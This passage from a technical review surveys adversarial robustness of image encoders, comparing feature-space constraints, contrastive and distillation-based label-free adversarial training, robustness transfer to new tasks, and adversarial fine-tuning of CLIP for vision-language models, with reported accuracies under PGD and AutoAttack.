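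*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) fixes a centre for each class before training, spreading the centres as evenly as possible, and penalises the squared distance between each picture's features and its class centre. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) instead constrains the classifier's gradients with respect to the input pixels. A second network learns to tell real pictures from pictures made from these gradients, and the classifier learns to fool it. The classifier's gradients should then look like objects, as those of robust networks do.

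### Constraining the features of attacked pictures

When Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the features of attacked pictures, they found that a truck altered to pass for a bird landed in the middle of the real birds. Their remedy compares three pictures: an attacked picture x + δ, an unmodified picture p of the same class, and an unmodified picture n of another class. With D for a distance based on the angle between two representations, the triplet loss is

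$$\big[D(x+\delta,\,p)-D(x+\delta,\,n)+m\big]_+ .$$

This term is zero once the attacked truck is closer to another truck than to the bird by at least a margin m. The full loss adds the cross-entropy on the attacked picture, which is ordinary adversarial training, and a small penalty on the length of the representations.

The choice of n matters a great deal because most birds are already far enough from the truck to satisfy the margin, so they contribute nothing to training. When n was drawn at random, accuracy under 20-step PGD with 20 restarts was 45.6%, barely above the 45.2% of adversarial training alone, and standard accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.0%. When n was the nearest wrong-class picture in the batch, Mao and colleagues reported 50.0% robust and 86.2% standard accuracy.

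Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, applied a similar idea to ImageNet. They pull the attacked picture's features u towards the features v that a separate, frozen encoder gives the unmodified picture, and away from the features v′ of many other pictures:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}+\sum_{v'}e^{u\cdot v'/\tau}} .$$

The constant τ sets how strongly the closest v′ dominate. Adding this constraint to the adversarial training of a ResNet-152 raised standard accuracy from 57.6% to 60.4% and accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD from 42.1% to 44.2%. The attack was allowed large perturbations, up to 16/255, but it had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is much harder than causing any wrong prediction.

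A network can also train on perturbed hidden features. In place of a change to the pixels, or in addition to one, the attacker adds a vector η of length at most r to the representation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le r} L\big(h(g(x)+\eta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This teaches the layers above to tolerate errors from the layers below. On its own it has the same loophole as the class centres, because an encoder that multiplies its features by ten makes η ten times less important. It also covers shifts that no change to the pixels could produce. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) avoids the loophole by fine-tuning networks that have already had adversarial training. (Researchers have since applied hidden-layer perturbations to language models.)

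### Keeping robust and non-robust features apart

Instead of discarding fragile features that predict the label, as adversarial training does, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, tried to keep them in a separate place. Their network has two encoders and a shared head that can use either representation or both. When an attack makes the network call a cat a dog, they reason, the robust features still belong to a cat and the non-robust ones now belong to a dog. They therefore train the robust branch to answer "cat" and the non-robust branch to answer "dog" on the same attacked picture x′. With ℓ for the cross-entropy, ŷ for the wrong label, and r, n and s for the predictions from the robust representation, the non-robust one and both together, the loss is

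$$\ell(s(x),y)+\ell(r(x),y)+\ell(n(x),y)+\ell(r(x'),y)+\ell(n(x'),\hat y).$$

The robust branch kept only 21.7% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10. A stronger version, which also trains that branch on attacks aimed at it, kept 39.9%, matching plain adversarial training in the same comparison. Using both representations gave 94.1% standard accuracy, compared with 95.1% for standard training. A user can choose between an accurate answer and a robust one for each picture, but the method does not give both at once because the accurate answer depends on the fragile features.

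Wang and colleagues also suggest flagging a picture as attacked if the two branches disagree. An attacker who knew this rule would look for a change that gives both branches the same wrong label. The robust branch already fails on about 60% of pictures under attack.

### Which constraints survived?

The table compares each method's originally reported robust accuracy with its accuracy under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein measured or RobustBench listed in April 2026. Figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, though some of the original evaluations used slightly different settings.

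| Method | Adversarial training | Standard | Reported robust | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-layer training | Yes | 87.80 | 53.04 | 49.12 |
| Metric learning | Yes | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| No constraint (Mądry and colleagues) | Yes | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| Fixed class centres | Yes | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Restricted hidden space | Unclear | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| Jacobian regularisation | Apparently not | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 |
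| Fixed class centres | No | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 |
| ClusTR | One-step | 91.03 | 74.04 | 0.00 |

The two rows for fixed class centres come closest to a controlled test, although the networks differ in depth. With adversarial training, the method was about as robust as adversarial training alone but lost more standard accuracy. Without adversarial training, it had no robust accuracy left. Croce and Hein broke this defence by changing the loss in PGD.

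The standard accuracy of the network with the restricted hidden space doesn't match that of any version described above, so it is unclear whether the network had adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues had checked for gradient masking and found none of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. But AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD alone lowered accuracy to 8.16%, so passing such checks evidently doesn't show that an attack is strong.

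ClusTR's 74.04% should have raised suspicion by its size alone, since it exceeds the 73.71% of the best network now on RobustBench without a known overestimate, a far larger model trained with 300 million synthetic images. A likely cause of the overestimate is that tight clusters flatten the loss. If an image lies 1σ from its own centre and 10σ from the nearest other centre, the classifier gives the other class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²², which is small enough to mask the gradient of the cross-entropy.

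Alfarra and colleagues did try an adaptive attack that raised the Magnet loss instead, and accuracy fell only to 66.52%. But that loss is flat in the same place, because with their α of 12.5 the bracket for this picture is about 12.5 + 0.5 − 50 = −37, which the plus sign turns into zero. They claimed robustness only against PGD and warned that other attacks might succeed.

For the methods that held up under stronger attacks, the constraint helps only a little. Metric learning's lead over adversarial training alone shrank from 4.8 points in its original evaluation to 3.4 under AutoAttack. Changes in network and training recipe matter as much. RobustBench lists 49.25% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a general software library, higher than both metric learning and latent-layer training, even though its features were not constrained.

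### MeanSparse

A more recent method alters a network after adversarial training has finished. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reason that small variations of a feature around its average are too common to carry much information, but give an attacker room to work. Before each activation function, they replace the feature's value a by

$$\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

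where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the training set. The weights do not change, and for CIFAR-10 the statistics take less than two minutes to compute.

If μ is 0.5, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, the operator maps every value from 0.25 to 0.75 to 0.5. Pushing a feature from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore leaves the output unchanged, but pushing it from 0.74 to 0.76 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.76, a change 13 times as large as the push. The operator's gradient is zero within the flat region, so PGD cannot use it to find that a slightly larger push would change the output.

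MeanSparse raised the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients, but offer two pieces of evidence that the gain is real. On a ResNet-18, it also improved accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack from 57.4% to 60.3%. But Square Attack is much weaker than PGD on this network, so it can miss perturbations that would fool the network. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids disturbing the features in the flat region, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. As they describe it, though, this attack still relied on the operator's gradients, which are zero for those features.

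The standard way to attack a network with such an operator is to run the operator normally when computing the output but replace it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. With this change to AutoAttack's two forms of PGD, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 73.10%, which is 0.6 points below the original network. The drop was larger on a second network, which scored 71.07% without MeanSparse. With MeanSparse, it scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the adaptive attack.

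AutoAttack was off by only two or three points here, far less than the errors that exposed ClusTR, but the claimed gains were even smaller. When a method adds a component to a network that is already robust, one check that takes little compute is to attack the original network and test the new one on the same altered pictures. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adds a block meant to draw disturbed features back to a stable point. The resulting network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the test included pictures made against the original network. The original network's own accuracy is 66.56%.

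### When is a gap in hidden space a guarantee?

Well-separated classes guarantee that a simple head can label ordinary pictures correctly, but guaranteeing robustness also requires a limit on how far a permitted change can move the representation. On CIFAR, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.0314 × √3,072, or 1.74. In the example where f lies 4 units from the boundary, the certificate therefore covers the whole budget only if 𝓛 is below 2.3.

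Measurements on unmodified pictures cannot establish such a limit. A search for the worst perturbation can show that the representation moves at least a certain distance, which is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Finding only small movements in a strong search is evidence for robustness, but a proof needs an upper bound on the movement, such as a bound on 𝓛.

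## Can robust representations be learned without labels?

Adversarial training needs a label for every training picture, because the attacker chooses each perturbation to raise the loss on the correct answer. Unlabelled pictures are far more plentiful, so a method that made encoders robust without labels could use much more data. Zhu and colleagues' mutual-information method was an early attempt, and most later ones adapt contrastive learning.

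### Making contrastive learning adversarial

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise when two pictures come from the same photograph. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes two views of each photograph by cropping, flipping and recolouring it at random. The encoder maps each view to a representation, and a small network called a projector maps the representation to a vector. Training pulls together the vectors of two views of the same photograph and pushes apart the vectors of different photographs. The encoder therefore has to ignore the crop and the colours and respond to what the photograph shows. Afterwards, researchers discard the projector, freeze the encoder and train a linear head on it with labels.

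The resulting network is accurate but fragile. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, report 91.3% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, but 0.6% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Their method, RoCL, applies adversarial training to the contrastive loss. For a view u, a set P of views it should match and a set N of views of other photographs, that loss is

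$$\ell(u;P,N)=-\ln\frac{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_p)/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_n)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ sets how strongly the closest vectors dominate. Suppose τ is 0.1, and a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of 100 views of other photographs. The loss is then 0.03. If an attacker lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.5 and raises one of the others to 0.8, the loss jumps to 3.1, and the network has in effect mistaken the picture for another photograph.

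Each RoCL training step makes two views u and u′ of a photograph and runs PGD on u to raise ℓ(u + δ; {u′}, N). With ũ for the attacked view, the encoder and projector then adjust their weights to lower

$$\ell(u;\{u',\tilde u\},N)+\lambda\,\ell(\tilde u;\{u'\},N).$$

The term weighted by λ matters because the other term is small whenever u is close to either of its two partners, even if ũ is far away.

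Labels are used only to train the classification head. Kim and colleagues trained it either on ordinary images or adversarially, and they call the adversarial version robust linear evaluation. In both cases, the test attack used the true labels and the gradients of the whole network. With a head trained on ordinary images, they reported 83.7% standard accuracy and 40.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 81.6% and 44.5% for supervised adversarial training. Training the head adversarially raised accuracy under PGD to 47.7%.

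Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 barely changed RoCL's robust accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered it a great deal. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports 26.1% for RoCL under AutoAttack and 46.2% for supervised adversarial training.

### Why the early versions trailed

Two successors, ACL and AdvCL, narrowed the gap to about nine points. ACL uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures. AdvCL adds a third view containing only fine detail, and also trains on pseudo-labels made by grouping pictures with similar features.

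Luo and colleagues blame the remaining gap on the random changes that produce the views. At full strength, a crop may keep as little as a tenth of the picture. By one statistical measure, the altered training pictures are six times as far from ordinary test pictures as those used in supervised adversarial training, so robustness learned on them may not carry over. Strong changes can also make classes impossible to separate. With the mild changes used in supervised training, the closest CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes are still more than 16/255 apart, which is twice the attacker's budget. Strong changes reduce that distance to nearly zero, because crops of two pictures from different classes can both be entirely black.

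Weakening the changes doesn't solve the problem, because contrastive learning relies on strong changes to group a class together without labels. These make views of different pictures in the class resemble each other. The best constant strength Luo and colleagues found gave 41.8% robust accuracy.

DynACL starts with data augmentation at full strength and weakens it in steps, by 5% of full strength every 50 passes through the data in a run of 1,000. It also gradually gives attacked pictures more weight in the loss. DynACL reached 45.0% robust accuracy. DynACL++ adds a short final stage, which clusters the training pictures by their features and trains the network adversarially using the clusters as pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy rose to 46.46%, compared with 37.62% for ACL and 46.23% for plain supervised adversarial training.

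DynACL++ matched supervised training only in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its standard accuracy there was 79.8%, compared with 84.4% for supervised training, and on CIFAR-100 its robust accuracy was three points lower. Its result with few labels may be more useful. When Luo and colleagues used labels for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500 in all), it had 76.8% standard and 47.0% robust accuracy.

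### Learning from a fragile teacher

A later approach separates learning good features from making them robust. DeACL (2022) first trains an ordinary self-supervised encoder, the teacher T, with no attacks. It then trains a student S to reproduce the teacher's features on clean pictures and to keep its own features steady under attack, by minimising

$$-\cos\big(T(x),S(x)\big)-\beta\cos\big(S(x),S(x+\delta)\big).$$

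The teacher has almost no robustness, so the student should not copy it too closely. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) therefore adds a projector to the student, so that the projected features can match the teacher's while the features before the projector differ. In a trial on CIFAR-100, adding a projector raised standard accuracy from 50.7% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy at about 24%. The full method applies the loss both before and after a frozen projector taken from the teacher, and gives the student more heavily altered images than it gives the teacher.

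The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent for an ordinary linear head on a frozen encoder. The ResNet-18 figures come from Luo and colleagues, and those for WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, come from Addepalli and colleagues. TRADES is a supervised form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version.

| Encoder training | Network | Standard | AutoAttack |
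|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with labels | ResNet-18 | 84.35 | 46.23 |
| RoCL | ResNet-18 | 77.90 | 26.12 |
| ACL | ResNet-18 | 79.32 | 37.62 |
| DynACL++ | ResNet-18 | 79.81 | 46.46 |
| TRADES, with labels | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.50 | 51.59 |
| DynACL++ | WideResNet-34-10 | 80.97 | 45.50 |
| DeACL | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.83 | 48.85 |
| ProFeAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.62 | 51.95 |

DynACL++ was no more robust with the larger network, while ProFeAT matched TRADES under attack and beat it by two points on clean images. ProFeAT's robustness also looks more genuine than that of its predecessors. A large drop in accuracy between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack suggests masked gradients, and ProFeAT dropped only 2.5 points, about the same as TRADES, whereas DeACL dropped 8 on the same network and RoCL dropped 16 on a ResNet-18.

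ProFeAT still appears to have the best label-free result on this test. Part of its lead over TRADES may come from pretraining rather than from training without labels, since the student starts from the teacher's weights. Luo and colleagues found that starting from a DynACL encoder also helped supervised adversarial training, raising a carefully tuned baseline from 49.0% to 50.5%. ProFeAT and TRADES are both far below the 73.71% of the best supervised CIFAR-10 network, which used much extra synthetic training data.

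It is less clear whether label-free training would gain as much from extra data, but there is a little evidence that it gains something. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, label-free adversarial fine-tuning on a collection almost three times the size of ImageNet worked slightly better than fine-tuning on ImageNet, even on test pictures from ImageNet classes.

### From one loss to another

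RoCL trains an encoder to distinguish individual photographs, but the head has to distinguish classes, such as cats and dogs. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, object that robustness on the contrastive loss need not carry over to the loss of a later task. They wanted a quantity to reduce during pretraining that would limit the damage on every later task.

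The distance an attack moves the representation is an obvious candidate, but it has the same loophole as the class centres, since an encoder can change it just by rescaling its features. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by having the encoder output a normal distribution p(z | x), as in the information bottleneck. They measure the attack's effect by the KL divergence between the distributions for the clean and attacked pictures. If the head's loss L can never exceed M, they prove that

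$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)\big]+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]} ,$$

where L(x, y) on the right is averaged over random draws of z. The expectation under the square root involves neither labels nor the task, so Nguyen and colleagues add it to the pretraining loss as a penalty.

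If an attack shifts the mean in one direction by d standard deviations and leaves the variance unchanged, the KL divergence is d²/2, and the bound adds Md/2 to the loss. With M = 5, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations adds 0.25. A shift of 2 adds 5, the maximum loss, so the bound no longer limits anything. Shrinking the mean and the noise together doesn't change d. Adding noise reduces d but makes clean pictures harder to tell apart, which raises the other term.

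The practical gain over RoCL was small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 40.3% to 42.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 83.7% to 82.3%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, robust accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.7%. A lead of two or three points is not convincing, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only with PGD. PGD badly overestimated RoCL's robustness, and the noise in their encoder could make the attack weaker still.

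DynACL++ provides better evidence for the objection itself. When Luo and colleagues added only its pseudo-label stage to ACL, robust accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.2%. Training against attacks on clusters, which resemble classes, evidently added robustness that training against attacks on single photographs had missed. But ACL reached 37.6% without that stage, so a large part of the robustness does carry over.

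### Scale without adversarial examples

All of these methods still run attacks during training. Ordinary pretraining would be simpler if enough pictures could make an encoder robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) seem at first to show that they can in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 standard vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, and measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had previously got right. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 for each tenfold increase in model size.

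Larger models usually train on more data, so these two trends overlap. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together and estimated that a tenfold increase in data lowers the failure rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by 12.5. On that estimate, increasing the training data from 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion would lower the failure rate by about two points. The best model was the largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder trained on 142 million selected pictures. It failed 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than models trained on 155 times as much data.

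However, the alterations were colour changes, patterned masks, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. Many were plainly visible. None used the model's gradients, which Zimmerli and colleagues list as a limitation. Their trends describe how well models cope with unusual pictures, not how well they withstand an attacker who searches for the worst small change.

DINOv2 was trained without labels, and adversarial attacks can fool it almost every time. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked eight versions on ImageNet using PGD at up to 8/255, with a root-mean-square change below about 2.6/255. Accuracy fell from between 80% and 86% to between 0.0% and 0.9%. The largest version scored 0.3%, although it did best in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests. An attack on the features alone, which used no head or labels, left them almost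 at right angles to the originals. Adding ten secret learned inputs to the model raised accuracy under attack to as much as 69.9%, but only on images made to fool the model without those inputs.

Comparisons of pretraining methods give a similar answer. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested seven self-supervised ResNet-50s and a supervised one on ImageNet. The best self-supervised network's accuracy fell from 74.6% without an attack to an average of 40.5% across many attacks, while the supervised network's fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. Three of the seven were less accurate under attack than the supervised network, and fine-tuning on a new task shrank the advantage of the rest. Averaging over attacks also overstates robustness, since a real attacker would use whichever one works.

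Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* that images made to attack a public encoder can still fool a classifier built on it, even after the classifier's owner has fine-tuned the encoder.

### Diffusion features under AutoAttack

Diffusion models are the most interesting candidate for robustness without adversarial training, because they learn to remove noise. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* lists standard accuracies of 71% to 82% for six heads on a frozen CIFAR-10 diffusion model. The best, an attention head, scored 56% under AutoAttack. That would beat ProFeAT without using any attacks in training.

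The other results for the same head make this figure hard to believe. The head scored 44% under APGD, an improved form of PGD, and 39% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture cannot score higher under AutoAttack than under APGD. Yet all three attention heads do, by about 12 points each.

The random noise in the feature extraction is a likely cause, because an altered picture that fooled the network with one draw of noise may not fool it with the next. Sampling error could also contribute. The standard and AutoAttack accuracies of all six heads are whole numbers, which would fit a test on only 100 pictures.

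The linear heads have the opposite problem. The head with 49% accuracy under 20-step PGD fell to 5% under AutoAttack, and another fell from 61% to 4%. Such large drops suggest masked gradients, or at least a PGD attack that was much too weak. Under 10-step PGD, the 49% head had 77.35% accuracy, about the same as its 77% with no attack.

The paper includes no attack that averages the gradient over the noise. In Huang, Chen and Lin's experiments, much of the apparent robustness disappeared under such an attack. The paper also doesn't give the perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, so its figure couldn't be compared with others in the field even if it were sound.

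## Does a robust encoder stay robust on new tasks?

Most tests of label-free encoders use training and test images from the same dataset. A robust encoder would be far more useful if it stayed robust on other data. One organisation could then run adversarial training once and publish the encoder, and everyone else could train heads for their own tasks with ordinary training.

### How much robustness can a new head lose?

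Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a limit on the damage an attack can do to a linear head on any task. It depends on the encoder's adversarial sensitivity, the furthest that a permitted change can move the representation, averaged over n pictures:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 .$$

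If the representation moves a distance s, the score of class c changes by at most ‖w_c‖ s. The cross-entropy then changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. Averaging over the pictures gives

$$\text{attacked loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_c\|w_c\|\;S .$$

Multiplying the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the right-hand side of the bound unchanged, so the bound avoids the rescaling loophole of the class-centre penalties. S alone changes with the scale of the features, so its values can only be compared across pictures for the same encoder. A user can measure S before training a head because it requires no labels.

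Nern and colleagues took two encoders, one adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet, and trained heads on unmodified pictures for three new tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They attacked with 20-step PGD, at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder but only 1/255 for the ImageNet one. The table gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent.

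| Encoder | New task | S before retraining | New head only | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
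| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

S was 1.0 on the CIFAR-100 encoder's training data and 1.27 on the ImageNet encoder's. When frozen and used on new tasks, the encoders kept much of their robustness wherever S stayed near its training-data value. The ImageNet encoder did well on photographs of scenes, but it failed on most CIFAR-10 pictures and every Fashion-MNIST picture after a change of only one brightness level.

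The small CIFAR-10 pictures had to be enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels to suit the ImageNet encoder, and this created blocks of constant colour unlike anything in ImageNet. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the pictures only to 128 by 128, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, even though S fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. A high S can therefore signal a loss of robustness, but it is a poor measure of how much will remain.

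The bound is very loose. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the largest weight norm was 4.4, so the bound allowed the loss to rise by up to 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or 8.6, but it rose by 0.74. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound would not have ruled out complete failure.

Nern and colleagues also tested the condition for a single picture, which requires the correct class's lead to be larger than the most an attacker could reduce it. Only 13.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures met this condition, though 42.2% were still classified correctly under attack. Even the 13.4% is not a certified figure, because they estimated the distances with PGD rather than using a proven bound.

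### Retraining the encoder

Retraining the whole network on unmodified pictures almost eliminated the CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image, but it made the ImageNet encoder much more robust on the two sets of enlarged pictures. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* found a loss similar to the CIFAR-100 encoder's within a single dataset once retraining reached the earlier layers.

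The changes in sensitivity after retraining are consistent with both results. Sensitivity rose from 0.98 to 8.93 for the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 and fell from 53.2 to 9.0 for the ImageNet encoder on Fashion-MNIST. Retraining probably makes an encoder less robust if it already suits the new pictures and more robust if it doesn't. The different attack budgets make the two results harder to compare, though, since a network that withstands changes of 1/255 may have no robustness at 8/255.

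A robust encoder may be worth fine-tuning even if no attack is likely. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and standard ImageNet networks on 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation, which outlines each object in a picture. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Adversarial training may therefore discard some information that is more useful for ImageNet's own labels than for other tasks. However, these results are for standard accuracy after transfer, so they don't show that the robustness survived.

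### Making CLIP robust

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, allows a stricter test because it needs no training for a new task. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching pictures and captions vectors that point in similar directions. In zero-shot classification, a user writes a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The text vectors act as the weights of a linear head, so a new list of class names gives a new head.

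Ordinary adversarial training with a new classification head would ruin this ability. As *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for such models, explains, it trains the image encoder without reference to the text encoder, so the two no longer match. TeCoA, the first adversarial fine-tuning method to address the problem, keeps the text encoder frozen and uses its vectors for the ImageNet class names. If s_k is the cosine similarity between the attacked picture and the name of class k, the attacker raises and the image encoder lowers

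$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues' *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original image encoder and trains a new encoder f, which starts out identical, to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

Like FARE, DeACL trains a student from a frozen teacher without labels. But FARE's target for the attacked picture is the teacher's own output, because its student is meant to directly replace the original encoder.

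### Replacing the encoder in a larger model

Many vision-language models, such as the widely used LLaVA, answer questions about pictures by passing CLIP's features to a language model. LLaVA's language model was trained on the features of f₀, so a new encoder is useful only if its features mean the same thing.

FARE's loss is designed to achieve this. Suppose that f(x + δ) lies within a distance r of f₀(x) for every permitted δ. Since δ can be zero, f(x) also lies within r of f₀(x). If r is small, the language model receives nearly the same features as the original encoder would produce from the clean picture, with or without an attack, so it needs no retraining. The condition also limits the encoder's sensitivity, since an attack can move f's features by at most 2r. Training makes r small only on average and only on pictures like those in the training set, so there is reason to expect the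 replacement to work, but it isn't guaranteed.

TeCoA only trains the encoder to match each picture to its own class name better than to other class names. Features that don't affect that match can change during training, even if the language model needs them to read a sign or count people.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, tested this by placing several fine-tuned encoders in LLaVA without changing the rest of it. Their own method, DAFT, adds a second term to FARE's loss. For an attacked picture with its correct caption p and the most similar wrong caption n in the batch, the added term is

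$$\big[\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_n)-\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_p)+0.2\big]_+ ,$$

where t_n and t_p are the captions' text vectors. This is the triplet loss from metric learning, with captions in place of other pictures.

The first number in each table cell is the score on unmodified images, and the second is the score under attacks at 2/255. Scores for zero-shot classification and question answering are percentages. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and can exceed 100.

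| Image encoder | Zero-shot classification | Captions (CIDEr) | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 / 0.0 | 102.4 / 5.9 | 55.3 / 2.5 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 / 26.9 | 64.7 / 26.6 | 43.0 / 26.1 |
| FARE | 58.3 / 37.7 | 82.7 / 39.2 | 48.1 / 29.0 |
| DAFT | 57.4 / 38.9 | 80.8 / 41.5 | 47.5 / 30.1 |

Robustness carried over to LLaVA, but ordinary performance fell considerably. The drop was largest on questions about written text in a picture, where accuracy fell from 45.3% with the original encoder to 26.4% with FARE and 17.0% with TeCoA. DAFT leads FARE by only one or two points, and it did slightly worse on unmodified pictures. The caption term was also a poor substitute for FARE's term, since it gave 33.7% robust accuracy in classification when used alone.

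TeCoA can probably do better than these results show. Wang and colleagues trained every method on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, to compare them on equal terms. COCO's labels cover only 80 kinds of object, often with several in one picture, whereas TeCoA was designed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Does it matter which pictures are used for fine-tuning?

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that earlier methods depart too far from CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses the same kind of data and loss as that training. It takes a million captioned pictures from the web, attacks each batch as a whole so that the pictures no longer match their captions, and trains the image encoder to match them again. The full version adds two penalties, one on shifts in a picture's features and one on shifts in its similarity to the captions.

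The evaluation used CLIP's ViT-B/32 version on 14 datasets, none of which supplied training images, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The robust average covers the PGD, AutoAttack and CW attacks. The other fine-tuned encoders were trained on ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Fine-tuning method | Standard | Robust average | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.03 | 2.35 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 22.08 | 20.97 |
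| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.00 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 34.87 | 33.89 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 25.41 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27 | 35.61 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP, full | 55.84 | 38.39 | 37.74 |

AdvFLYP was the most robust on average, while FARE kept the most standard accuracy. Adding only the feature penalty raised AdvFLYP's standard accuracy to 57.50% with almost no change in robustness. Adding only the similarity penalty raised AdvFLYP's AutoAttack accuracy to 37.40% but slightly lowered its standard accuracy.

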